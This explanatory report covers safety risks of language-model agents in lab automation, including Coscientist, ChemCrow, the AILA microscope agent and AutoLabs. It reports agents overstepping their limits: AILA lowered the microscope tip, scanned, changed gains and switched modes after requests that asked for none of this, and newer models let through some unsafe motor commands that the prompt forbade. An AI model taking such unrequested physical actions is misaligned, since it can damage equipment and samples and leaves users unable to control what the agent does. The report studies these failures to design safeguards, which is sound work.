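# Safety risks of language-model agents in autonomous scientific research and in task automation outside their intended domain

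## What research agents are and what lies outside their intended domain

A research agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a scientific task. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The agent may search the literature, write and run analysis code, or send commands to laboratory instruments. Chemists presented two influential early examples in 2023, and researchers have since built agents for work ranging from chemical analysis to calibrating quantum processors.

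Research agents raise their own safety issues because they can act. A language model alone might describe a chemical reaction, whereas an agent with robotic equipment could run the reaction. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Risks of AI scientists*. A reader can ignore an error in text, but if an agent gives a robot the wrong volume, the error affects the sample, and the agent then reasons from the results.

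### One request, step by step

In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) gave their agent, Coscientist, a 96-well laboratory plate in which three wells held coloured liquid, one red, one yellow and one blue. Coscientist had to work out which colour was where, with no prior information.

The language model received the request as text, along with a description of the commands it could use. It first had a pipetting robot prepare small samples of the solutions, then requested a measurement of how strongly the samples absorb ultraviolet and visible light. It received the name of a file containing a spectrum for each well. The model wrote a Python program to find the wavelength at which each well absorbed most, and from the output it correctly identified the colours and their positions. However, someone had to prompt it to think through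 how different colours absorb light (a red liquid looks red because it absorbs mostly other colours).

A research agent works in a loop. The model starts with a goal, plans, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it gives a final answer instead of making another call. The model only writes text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into commands. ChemCrow, the agent that Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) present in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, shows this clearly. The software gives the model a list of tools and instructions to write in a fixed format. Under "Thought", the model writes where the task stands and what should come next. Under "Action" it names a tool, and under "Action Input" it writes what to send to that tool. Text generation then pauses while the software runs the tool. The software returns the output to the model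 under the heading "Observation", and the model writes its next Thought.

The *base model* is the language model inside an agent. (Machine-learning researchers also use this term for a model before its final stages of training, but this report does not.) The *scaffold* is the software around the base model that prompts it, routes its tool calls and keeps its history. A *tool* is any program, database or instrument that the agent can call, such as a calculator or a mass spectrometer. The *trace* is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and written reasoning in one run.

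Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A good score therefore does not automatically carry over to an agent with the same base model but different tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the same reasoning to safety, stating that a safe model is not enough if the prompts, tools or environment are unsafe.

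Anthropic also separates the trace from the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. It matters at least as much for safety that an agent can reach the right outcome through a step it should never have taken, which a pass-or-fail score will not show. This is one reason why Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want evaluators to analyse the logs as well. The reasoning in a trace may not be reliable, though, because it is also text from the model, and Tang and colleagues point to research in which models gave unfaithful explanations of their answers.

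### The chemistry agents of 2023

Coscientist ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its planning module had four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, consulting technical documentation and carrying out experiments. It sent the experiments to an Opentrons OT-2, a pipetting robot, or to Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely through code. Boiko and colleagues tested it on six kinds of task, from planning syntheses of known compounds to improving reaction yields using earlier data. In one of the harder tests, it looked up two standard reactions, picked the reagents from a plate of stock solutions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. Both reactions gave the target product. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

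ChemCrow also ran on GPT-4 and had 18 expert-designed tools, including tools for predicting reactions, looking up molecules and checking safety information. It planned syntheses and sent them to RoboRXN, IBM Research's cloud-connected synthesis robot, which made an insect repellent and three known catalysts. The platform rejects some procedures, typically for problems such as too little solvent. ChemCrow read the validation messages and revised the procedure until it passed, which a person usually has to do. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the individual tools would probably have got the same result, but ChemCrow automated the steps in between.

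Both systems are now outdated. Kosmos, a later system, works for hours at a time, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code per task. *Speak to a Protein*, a paper on protein analysis, mentions Kosmos among its predecessors.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Each cycle consists of designing an experiment, making the samples, testing them, and analysing the results to design the next experiment. Automation of the making and testing is well advanced, but the step from analysis back to design has usually needed a person every time. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 5 for this step.

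One research agent used a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Chemists had prepared a plate of 28 wells by hand. Twenty-four wells held reactions that tested different oxidants for making a dye, and four held controls. The agent had to find the well with the most product. It chose a well and submitted it for measurement. Fixed analysis software extracted the signals from the completed data file, and the agent interpreted them, recorded a result and flagged samples that seemed to have failed. It then chose another well, requested a repeat measurement or ended the campaign.

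A researcher approved the objective, method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells beforehand, and software checked each submission against these limits. The agent needed no further approval to act within them. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without receiving a message from a researcher. The trace from the main campaign room contains 465 tool calls.

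### The intended domain and three ways out of it

An agent's intended domain is the set of tasks, tools and conditions its developers built and tested it for. Liu and colleagues' agent has a small intended domain, consisting of one reaction system, one instrument workflow and one campaign, in which the agent chose measurements but never started a reaction.

The closest formal idea comes from vehicle automation, where engineers speak of an "operational design domain", the conditions under which they designed an automated system to operate. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, adapts the idea and writes the domain as a set of permitted states:

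C = {x ∈ X : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

Here x is the state of the laboratory at a given moment, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of equipment, the stocks of material and progress through the procedure. X contains every state the laboratory could be in. Each cᵢ represents one of m rules, and its value is zero or less when the laboratory obeys that rule. If a vessel must not exceed 80 °C, cᵢ is its temperature in °C minus 80. The laboratory is inside its domain only while it obeys all the rules. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) gives typical candidates for these rules: container volumes, clearances between moving parts, maximum shaking speeds and tables of which chemicals are compatible.

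Laboratories need such rules because a command can be valid code and still go wrong physically, a problem that *Safe-SDL* calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". In a mild case, Coscientist's code for an analysis at Emerald Cloud Lab ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample.

But rules about physical states do not capture purpose. A robot can respect every temperature and volume limit while the agent directing it works on a question that nobody has tested it on and reports a wrong answer. The intended domain therefore has to include the task as well as the equipment, and an agent can leave it in three ways:

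- It gets a new task with the same tools. An agent that has chosen which well to measure now has to decide when to take samples from a reaction in progress.
- It gets a new tool or instrument. Coscientist had to program a heater–shaker that came out after GPT-4's training data ended.
- It moves from a set procedure to an open question. An agent that calibrates a quantum processor from written instructions now has to find out why the calibration keeps drifting.

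Liu and colleagues say the change from choosing wells to choosing sampling times still needs testing. The instrument and the safety checks would stay the same, so the software might not detect that the agent had moved to an untested kind of task.

Coscientist first used a nonexistent command name for the heater–shaker. It then consulted the documentation and corrected the program, which ran. This is encouraging, but a made-up command name is about the easiest kind of error to recover from because the software rejects it, whereas a plausible but wrong temperature would have produced no error message.

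Extra tools may also make an agent worse at using the ones it has. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, cite evidence that performance falls as the list of tools and the history of past actions grow. In one study they cite, success dropped to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. That figure is now out of date, given the 465 calls in the dye campaign. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, which had the dye agent re-read saved records at every turn instead of relying on the earlier conversation. So the length of a run alone is no longer much of an obstacle, at least on a familiar instrument. Liu and colleagues have also not yet tested whether the same safeguards hold on a different one.

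Cao and colleagues built a system of agents that splits written instructions into stages, each with a single instruction and a rule for choosing the next stage from the result. Following these stages, the system ran experiments on a superconducting quantum processor for hours and matched human performance in producing and characterising entangled states. An agent working on an open question has no written procedure to follow, so it has to decide what to try, what would count against its idea and when to stop, and a supervisor can't check its steps against a procedure.

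Research agents are easy to take outside their intended domain, and developers often want them to be. Bran and colleagues designed ChemCrow so that users could adapt it to new applications by adding tools. They thought the original tools didn't need extensive safeguards, since the risks resembled those of using the same tools individually, but they accepted that new tools could require more. The safeguards in the dye campaign also depend on its setting. Its software checks control which requests reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. This seems reasonable for measuring samples that chemists have already prepared, but it would not be enough for an agent whose decisions start new reactions.

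Much of the published evidence comes from agents working well within their intended domain. According to the review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most language-model studies in catalysis are still proofs of concept, with constrained tasks, curated tools and substantial human oversight. Success under those conditions is fairly weak evidence of what happens when one of them changes.

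### A classification of the risks

Tang and colleagues classify the risks of what they call AI scientists in three ways, one of which is by user intent. Some users ask for harmful help openly or split a harmful goal into innocent-looking parts. In other cases, a legitimate request leads to a dangerous step or product. This report focuses on unintended harm and error, and discusses deliberate misuse only where it is relevant to a case.

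The classification also groups risks by scientific domain (chemical, biological, radiological, physical, informational and emerging technology) and by whether they affect the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy. These categories overlap. For example, an agent that follows every step of a synthesis correctly but still produces a toxic gas has caused an unintended chemical risk to human health.

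Tang and colleagues then divide the agent itself into five modules and list the weaknesses of each.

| Module | What it does | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Produces the text and reasoning | Factual errors, manipulation through prompts, poor reasoning, outdated knowledge |
| Planning | Breaks the task into steps | Blindness to long-term risks, wasted resources and endless loops, trouble with several goals at once |
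| Action | Carries out the steps by calling tools | Too little supervision of tool use, few rules for how people and agents interact |
| External tools | Connect the agent to software and equipment | Wrong commands with real consequences, such as a spill from a robotic arm |
| Memory and knowledge | Stores results and retrieves information | Gaps in specialist safety knowledge, thin human feedback, misread signals from the environment, unreliable sources |

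Some of these weaknesses are easy to identify in practice. The heater–shaker mistake came from outdated knowledge in the base model. In the dye campaign, software blocked three repeated identical calls that could have turned into an endless loop. Other failures, such as the air bubble at Emerald Cloud Lab, are harder to classify. That failure involved both a tool and missing feedback from the environment, which the classification puts under memory and knowledge. The modules are probably more useful as a checklist of where to look than as a way to assign each failure a single cause.

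The article is a perspective, a journal paper that argues for a position. Tang and colleagues use examples to build a case for safeguards covering users, agents and their environment. They did not measure failure rates, or develop or test exploits against existing systems. They write that their analysis does not currently apply to robustly designed systems with comprehensive safety measures and domain expertise. That exemption is hard to apply because they set no threshold for "robust", so after an accident anyone can say that the system was not robust enough.

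Some of the content is also old. The classification comes from a 2024 preprint by Tang, Jin and colleagues, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, which used Coscientist and ChemCrow as its leading examples. The claim that language models struggle with deep logical reasoning rests on papers from 2022 and 2023, and models have since become far better at it. The concerns about agents using tools unsupervised and misreading their surroundings are less outdated, because those risks depend as much on how people connect an agent to a laboratory as on how well its base model reasons.

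## AILA: an agent that took unrequested actions on a microscope

AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant) is a language-model agent that operates an atomic force microscope. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 tasks in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. In some runs, AILA took steps that nobody had asked for. After one request to change a software setting, it also ordered the microscope to lower its probe and start scanning. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking".

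All four base models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The logs are still useful because they record what the agent had read just before each unrequested action, which helps explain why the agent took it.

### How an atomic force microscope works

An atomic force microscope maps the height of a surface by moving a very sharp tip back and forth across it, line by line. The tip sits at the end of a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam. When the tip passes over a bump, the forces between tip and sample bend the cantilever, and a light detector picks up the bending. A controller then raises or lowers the tip (or the sample) until the bending returns to a chosen value, the setpoint. The microscope builds the height map from these adjustments.

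Three numbers, the P, I and D gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, the error built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. The tip lags behind the surface if the gains are too low, and the controller overcorrects and adds noise to the image if they are too high. Operators can check the gains by comparing the forward and backward passes over the same line, which should give nearly the same profile.

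Before a scan, the microscope must lower its tip to the surface, a step operators call the approach. A tip that lands too hard can become blunt or break, and it can scratch the sample. A blunt tip is easy to miss because it still produces an image, though a less accurate one. Normal scanning also wears the tip.

### How AILA runs the microscope

A planner reads the user's request and passes it to one of two agents, each with its own prompt and tools. The AFM Handler controls the microscope, and the Data Handler analyses the images. A handler that gets stuck starts its reply with "NEED HELP", and ordinary software then passes the task to the other handler. A reply that starts with "FINAL ANSWER" ends the run.

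The AFM Handler has two tools. The Document Retriever searches short pieces of example code that Mandal and colleagues took from the microscope's documentation. The Code Executor runs the Python code that the handler writes, which moves the real instrument, and returns a success message or an error. If the code fails, the handler reads the error and tries again, up to 20 times. The handler's prompt asks it to adapt the retrieved code because new code might damage the microscope, but the Code Executor runs whatever code it receives.

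The Data Handler also has two tools. One extracts measurements such as roughness and friction from saved images. The other tunes the gains by trial and error, taking three images in each of 15 rounds and favouring the settings that make the forward and backward passes match best.

AILA could complete some fairly long experiments with GPT-4o as its base model. In one, it raised the setpoint from 0.2 to 1.2 volts in steps of 0.2, took an image at each value, calculated the average friction and plotted the results, all in under five and a half minutes. But when the user left out the two keywords, or wrote them in lower case, AILA did only part of the task.

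### What AFMBench measured

The 100 tasks make up a benchmark called AFMBench. They range from setting the image width to 200 nanometres to taking two images of different sizes at the same spot and calculating the friction and roughness of each. Mandal and colleagues classify 56 tasks as basic and 44 as advanced. They ran each task three times with each of four base models and checked the results in the microscope's software and in the logs. A fully correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct answer 0.5.

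AFMBench's main strength is that it uses a real microscope. *LabOSBench* (2026), a later benchmark for instrument control, runs on web-based simulators, which cannot fully reproduce calibration uncertainty or the ways real equipment fails. However, about a third of AFMBench's tasks don't test instrument control, because they never involve the AFM Handler. Some of these only require AILA to open a saved image and, for example, count the squares in it.

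GPT-4o did best overall. It scored 88.3% on tasks that only required documentation, which mostly means finding the right command and running it. It scored 56.7% on calculation, 33.3% on analysis, and 23.3% on tasks that combined documentation with analysis. The analysis may have been weak partly because the models could not see the images. They worked from text, numbers and the coordinates of features that other software had detected. Agents that prepare chemical mixtures also make calculation errors, though no images are involved.

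An earlier version of the work, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), includes overall success rates for all four models:

| Base model | Average success | Trials with an error | Most common error (share of all trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 29% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 51.6% | Wrong handler (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 60.6% | Faulty code (32%) |
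| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | 66.6% | Faulty code (32%) |

Claude's result surprised Mandal and colleagues because Claude had consistently beaten the other models at answering written questions about materials science. They conclude that knowledge of a field does not translate into experimental ability. This is a fair warning against choosing a laboratory agent by its scores on written questions, but I read the evidence more narrowly.

 

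Claude nearly matched GPT-4o on documentation tasks (85.3%). Its largest problem was sending work to the wrong handler, such as asking the AFM Handler to count squares in a saved image, which suggests difficulty with this particular scaffold more than a lack of experimental skill.

Mandal and colleagues tested whether the scaffold caused the weak performance by rerunning ten tasks with Claude using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Claude scored 37% with it and 43% with the original software, so they attributed the weakness to the model. But Claude had the same prompt and functions both times, so confusing tool descriptions could still be the cause. The same group studied the reasoning of research agents in a separate 2026 paper.

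### Counting the errors

GPT-4o made an error in 87 of its 300 trials (29%). The percentages for each type of error work out to 65 trials with faulty code (21.7%), 17 in which it did not keep to its instructions (5.7%), four with the wrong handler (1.3%) and one with the wrong tool (0.3%). These add up to 87, so each failed trial has one label, and a trial with both faulty code and an unrequested action would count only once. The published figure of 5.7% for instruction errors is almost certainly correct. The preprint gives 15%, but the four types would then add up to 38.3%, more than the total of 29%.

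Mandal and colleagues count a task as successful only if all three trials succeed, but they count errors trial by trial, which shows how often each kind of mistake happens. The 29% error rate therefore doesn't imply that AILA could reliably do 71 of the 100 tasks. The 87 failures would affect only 29 tasks if the same tasks failed every time, but 87 tasks if no task failed more than once.

The success rates by task type seem to follow yet another rule. There were ten pure calculation tasks, so counting only those that succeeded all three times would give a multiple of 10%, but GPT-4o's 56.7% matches 17 points out of a possible 30. The 88.3% for documentation is also an average score that includes half points, not the share of tasks that succeeded every time.

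The 5.7% is also an imperfect measure of danger, because evaluators marked any run with extra experimental steps as incorrect, even if the final result was right, and some of those steps were harmless. Mandal and colleagues do not sort the 17 trials by how much damage each could have done. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, point out that AFMBench has no systematic measure of safety. Their own benchmark, for an agent that processes X-ray data at Argonne National Laboratory, labels each task by whether a wrong action would have no consequence, waste computing time, waste time on the X-ray beam or damage equipment.

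### The cantilever request

The best-known example began with a request to change the cantilever setting in the microscope's software to Dyn190Al, a probe model. This setting only records which probe the microscope is using, so changing it does not swap the probe.

GPT-4o looked up the code, changed the setting and received a success message. The task was now complete, but GPT-4o went on to look up more code and told the microscope to approach the surface. It then searched for scanning code and started a scan. Its final answer listed all three actions.

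Mandal and colleagues describe the tip movements as potentially risky but report no damage. The risk depends on what the user was doing. Someone who changes this setting may be about to replace the probe, or may have just replaced it and not yet realigned the laser that measures its bending, and either would be a bad time to lower the tip. The published log is abridged and shows no progress messages from the approach, so it is better evidence of what GPT-4o ordered than of how far the tip moved.

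Mandal and colleagues published two other examples in the supplement to the preprint's first version. In one, the user asked AILA to start scanning. AILA first changed eight settings, including the image size, the setpoint and two of the gains, then approached the surface and started the scan. Approaching the surface was arguably reasonable, since the tip has to reach it before it can produce an image. Changing the gains is harder to defend. AILA set the P gain to 3,100, whereas its own tuning routine later settled on about 249 for a calibration sample.

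In the other example, the user asked for an image and a friction measurement. AILA took the image but found no friction data in the file. It then switched the microscope from the mode the user had chosen to one that records sideways forces, and told the user to scan again. This looks more like an attempt to solve the problem without asking permission.

### Did the model act from memory?

Mandal and colleagues suggest that agents take such steps "potentially based on memory" instead of following instructions. They presumably mean habits from training. Example scripts for these microscopes often set the parameters, approach the surface and scan, so a model that has completed the first step might go on to the others. *The autonomous microscope*, Körner's article from the University of Jena, gives a similar explanation, quoting the study's co-author Lothar Wondraczek, a materials scientist, who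 warns that automated laboratories must do what people intend and not what is "usual".

This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation in AILA's prompt. The AFM Handler is instructed to follow a list of steps accurately when capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", and scan. In the cantilever example, GPT-4o changed a parameter, approached and scanned, in that order. It may have applied the image-capture steps to a task that didn't call for an image. It still made a mistake, because nobody had directed it to approach, but the routine was in its prompt, so it didn't need to recall one from training.

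The scanning example also supports this. All eight values that AILA set, including the P gain of 3,100, match sample values in the code it had just retrieved. AILA copied them despite an instruction in the code's comments to update only the requested parameters.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two explanations by removing the list of steps from the prompt and repeating the cantilever request. If the model still approached and scanned, that would support the memory explanation. Researchers could also change the sample values in the documentation to see whether the model copies the new ones, or invent an instrument with an unusual order of operations to see whether the model falls back on the common order. Mandal and colleagues ran none of these tests. They varied the wording of one request, for the friction experiment, but measured whether AILA finished the task, not whether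 it added steps.

If the prompt caused the unrequested actions, a developer can fix the problem quickly by rewriting it. Behavior learned in training would be harder to remove and could appear with any instrument that resembles one in the training data.

### The safeguards and the evidence for them

Mandal and colleagues divided the microscope's functions into general and critical operations. Critical operations include factory calibration and laser alignment, where even a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They removed the documentation for these operations from AILA's library and reserved them for trained people. They also told AILA not to install software and allowed it to write code freely only for image analysis.

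Withholding documentation makes a mistake less likely but does not prevent one. The functions still exist in the microscope's software, and a model may know or guess a command that its library leaves out, as Coscientist did when it invented a heater–shaker command. This safeguard would be especially weak if Mandal and colleagues are right about memory, because a model acting from memory does not need the documentation.

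It also would not have prevented the cantilever incident, where the danger came from moving the tip at the wrong time. Moving the tip is a general operation that the agent must be allowed to perform, because the microscope cannot take an image without it.

The evidence for the installation ban is one logged request to install NumPy, a common Python library. The AFM Handler replied that it could not install packages and told the user how to do it. But the ban appears in the description of one of the Data Handler's image-analysis tools, which the AFM Handler did not have, so it may have refused for some other reason. A harder test would give AILA a task it could finish only by installing something. Mandal and colleagues describe no test of whether AILA could reach the critical microscope functions.

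AILA's developers considered having a person review risky actions and accepted that this could make the system more robust, but left it out because waiting for people would slow down an autonomous laboratory. That is a reasonable concern for a long overnight experiment, but less so for most of AFMBench, where someone has just typed a request and GPT-4o completes a successful run in about 11 seconds on average. Approval can also be limited to certain steps. *EAA* (2026) describes an agent for characterising materials that lets users choose which tools need human approval and requires it by default for tools that run Python code. AILA's Code Executor also runs Python code.

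### Newer agents on similar instruments

Current models can handle much harder work with a delicate tip. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures a tiny electric current between a tip and a conducting surface. The agents had to repair a bad tip by applying voltage pulses or pressing it into the sample. They could not know beforehand whether an attempt would make the tip better or worse.

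A person trained the agent and at first had to approve its actions. Later, an agent running on GPT-5.6 repaired a deliberately spoiled tip in 71 minutes without any human messages. When a scan showed a protrusion rising towards the tip, the agent withdrew. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 repaired another tip despite a jammed positioning motor, though the researchers had told it about the jam. A human expert confirmed both results. These are only two runs, but they go far beyond anything in AFMBench.

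The agents did worse when the researchers did not tell them about a fault. In an earlier run with the jammed motor, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it, so it ordered longer movements. Unlike AILA in the cantilever example, it was working on its assigned task, but its wrong explanation led it to push a faulty machine harder. It could not change the motor's voltage because Cheng and colleagues had disabled that control for safety.

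Some evidence suggests that newer systems still overrun their tasks. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, ran 1,949 tests of agents for a Carl Zeiss X-ray microscope. Systems with two agents exceeded their limits on time, model calls or tool calls more often than systems with one. Johnson and Abshire connect this to earlier reports of agents that keep acting after the task is effectively complete. The link is indirect, since an agent can also exceed its limits by repeatedly retrying a failing step.

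Johnson and Abshire's results also cast doubt on AILA's use of several agents. Mandal and colleagues favour this design over a single agent because, on just ten tasks, GPT-4o scored 70% with the handlers and 58% without them. Johnson and Abshire found no consistent benefit from extra agents. They also found that results on known tests predicted which configurations would pass a new test only slightly better than guessing, with a score of about 0.55 compared with 0.5.

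Developers have moved more of the safety rules into code. Tripathi and colleagues tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 50 requests for unsafe movements of simulated motors. With the safety rules only in the prompt, the models let through 15 unsafe commands in 200 trials. With the same rules in the software that controls the motors, none got through, which is unsurprising because the software blocks exactly the commands that the test counts as unsafe. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that newer models still break written safety rules under pressure. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) describes a similar approach for a magnetic microscope, with fixed limits on settings, step sizes and pulse durations that the agent cannot change.

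Limits of this kind stop extreme movements, but they would allow an ordinary approach to the surface. To stop AILA after the cantilever request, the software would also have to check each action against what the current task allows. The dye campaign had a similar restriction, because a researcher approved the wells and the number of injections beforehand. The equivalent for the cantilever request would be permission to change one setting, with the tip locked in place.

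## AutoLabs: calculation errors in instructions for a laboratory robot

AutoLabs is a language-model agent that turns a chemist's written request into instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids and powders. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues built it at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Their paper, *AutoLabs* (2026), compares the chemical amounts in the agent's instructions with the correct ones. The amounts were often far from correct when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and much closer when it ran on a model trained to work through problems step by step.

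GPT-4o was also weak at AFMBench's calculation tasks. Calculation errors are easy to miss in a chemistry laboratory because the robot dispenses whatever volume its instructions specify, and a clear liquid looks the same at the wrong concentration as at the right one.

### Four kinds of calculation error

A language model writes numbers the same way it writes words, by predicting the next piece of text, and does not multiply the way a calculator does. Models usually get short calculations right, but longer ones need intermediate steps, which older chat models often skipped or garbled. Developers mainly address this by training the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers (a "reasoning model") or by giving it a calculator as a tool.

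A calculator only fixes one of the four ways in which a calculation can go wrong:

- Faulty arithmetic: the model sets up the right sum and gets the wrong answer.
- A misread quantity: the model does correct arithmetic on the wrong number, for example by treating a dilute solution as a pure chemical.
- Wrong units: the model writes 0.5 where the robot needs 500, because it worked in millilitres and the robot works in microlitres (µL, thousandths of a millilitre).
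- A wrong argument: the model calls a calculator that works perfectly but gives it the wrong input. (An "argument" is a value that a program receives as input.)

Someone who rechecks the arithmetic will find only the first kind. To find the others, they have to go back to the request and check where each number came from.

### From request to robot file

The robot is Unchained Labs' Big Kahuna, which can prepare many samples in one run. A user describes the experiment to a supervisor agent, whose prompt covers the available vial sizes, the format for each step and some good laboratory practice, such as adding solids before liquids. The supervisor divides the work among five other agents, which clarify the request with the user, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add heating and stirring, and write the final steps in a fixed format. A self-check agent reviews the steps, and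 the user then picks hardware options such as pipette tip size.

Ordinary software uses fixed rules to translate the finished steps into the file that controls the robot. A language model could write this file, but Panapitiya and colleagues found that the rules did so with perfect accuracy and avoided the cost of having a model generate a very long file. The rules prevent formatting mistakes, but they copy a wrong volume into the file unchanged. A person must approve the procedure before the robot runs it.

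The instrument's limits are mostly written in the prompt. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the model will follow them, especially in long conversations. Newer models still broke some written safety rules in Tripathi and colleagues' motor tests, so it seems better to put the limits in the translation software.

The calculation agent has four tools, all short Python functions:

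- One converts a chemical's weight into a volume.
- One converts a number of moles (the unit chemists use to count molecules) into a volume.
- One works out how many moles per litre a percentage solution contains.
- One calculates how much of two chemicals to mix for a given total concentration, ratio and volume.

These functions need to know each chemical's molecular weight, density or both. According to the article's results section, the molecular weights come from a curated set of values from PubChem, a public chemistry database, but according to its methods section, they come from a call to a language model. In both sections, the densities come from a language model. An exact calculation may therefore use a number that a model supplied from memory.

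AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, a language model answers narrow questions about known problems, such as units, waiting times and the layout of the plate that holds the vials. In an unguided check, a reasoning model gets the whole conversation and looks for any mistake up to five times, stopping when it finds none. Both kinds use a language model to catch a language model's errors, so a misunderstanding that the two models share could go undetected.

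### The five experiments and nRMSE

Panapitiya and colleagues wrote five requests of increasing difficulty and a correct procedure for each, with between 6 and 21 steps. Experiment 1 is a request for eight calibration samples, each with a different amount of one chemical in a solvent. Experiment 2 is a request for a set of electrolyte solutions. Experiment 3 is a synthesis on one plate of vials, Experiment 4 requires a second plate for diluted samples, and Experiment 5 adds six reaction times.

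The evaluation covered 20 configurations of AutoLabs. Eight used GPT-4o throughout, eight used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini throughout, and four used o3-mini only for the agent that clarifies the request. The configurations also differed in whether they had one agent or several, whether they had the calculation tools, and which self-checks they used. Each configuration attempted each of the five experiments ten times, for a total of 1,000 runs. No person took part. Whenever AutoLabs asked a question, it received the same automatic reply, which was to use its best judgement.

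The main measure of wrong amounts is the normalised root-mean-square error, or nRMSE:

nRMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (gᵢ − rᵢ)² ] ÷ (r_max − r_min)

Each i stands for one chemical in one vial, and N is the number of these chemical-vial pairs. The amount in AutoLabs' procedure is gᵢ, and the amount in the correct procedure is rᵢ. A chemical missing from one of the procedures counts as zero there. The numerator is a typical error, with squaring giving large errors more weight. The denominator is the range of the correct amounts, which is the largest minus the smallest. An nRMSE of 0 means every amount is right, and 0.10 means the typical error is a tenth of that range.

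### The 1% stock solution

Experiment 2 contains the clearest example of a misread quantity. The user wants vials of 500 µL with between 0% and 1% of an additive, called a modifier in the request. The modifier comes as a stock solution of 1% modifier in solvent. Configurations without a reasoning model treated this stock as pure modifier.

As an illustration, suppose a 500 µL vial needs 0.2% modifier, which is 1 µL (500 × 0.002). If the stock is 1% modifier, the robot has to dispense 100 µL of it. An agent that mistakes the stock for pure modifier dispenses only 1 µL, which contains 0.01 µL of modifier. The vial ends up at 0.002%, 100 times too weak.

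If the robot fills each vial to 500 µL with solvent, the correct recipe is 100 µL of stock and 400 µL of solvent, and the wrong one is 1 µL and 499 µL. Both amounts are off by 99 µL, and the range of correct amounts is 300 µL, so the nRMSE for these two liquids is 0.33.

The mistake would be hard to spot from the results because every vial in the series would be too weak by the same factor, so the concentrations would still rise in even steps. A chemist who measured these samples might conclude that the modifier has no effect. A limit on volumes would not help much, since every vial would hold the right total volume.

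### What reduced the errors

Reasoning models mostly read the stock solution correctly. In Experiment 2, nRMSE fell by 82% in single-agent systems and 89% in multi-agent systems. The average reductions were 75% and 83%, respectively. In Experiment 4, the single-agent error fell from 0.25 with GPT-4o to 0.10 with o3-mini. A multi-agent o3-mini system with calculation tools and guided self-checks had the lowest average error across all five experiments, about 0.03.

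Panapitiya and colleagues also compare a single GPT-4o agent with a team of o3-mini agents and conclude that a multi-agent design is necessary. But that comparison changes both the model and the number of agents, and a single o3-mini agent already achieves most of the improvement. In microscopy, Johnson and Abshire found no consistent benefit from extra agents.

The calculators probably contributed little to the best result, because the agents that ran entirely on o3-mini rarely used them. For the other agents, the calculators generally reduced errors in Experiments 4 and 5, where one of the functions fitted the task closely, but they increased errors in Experiment 3.

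That increase came largely from a wrong argument in a tool call. Experiment 3 uses a 28% solution of ammonia in water, and the concentration tool reads the percentage from the chemical's name. The agent passed "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the tool returned the wrong concentration. If the tool assumed, for example, that the ammonia was a pure liquid, the agent would add little more than a third of the solution it needed, because the pure liquid contains about 40 moles per litre and the 28% solution about 15. This mistake would be harder to make if the tool required the percentage as a separate number.

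Unguided self-checks reduced nRMSE by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other groups. These checks always ran on o3-mini, so part of the reduction may come from the better model rather than the checking. Guided checks were better at correcting the list of steps.

Reasoning models also introduced a new problem by splitting the water for a vial across several steps, despite instructions in both the prompt and the guided checks to use as few steps as possible. Only 74% of the chemical additions in the all-o3-mini multi-agent systems matched the correct procedure, compared with 87% in the mixed systems. The total amount of water could still be right, so the extra steps are mainly inefficient. But here a more capable model followed instructions less closely, and the same behavior could do harm in a reaction where the order or speed of addition matters.

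### How much an nRMSE of 0.03 can hide

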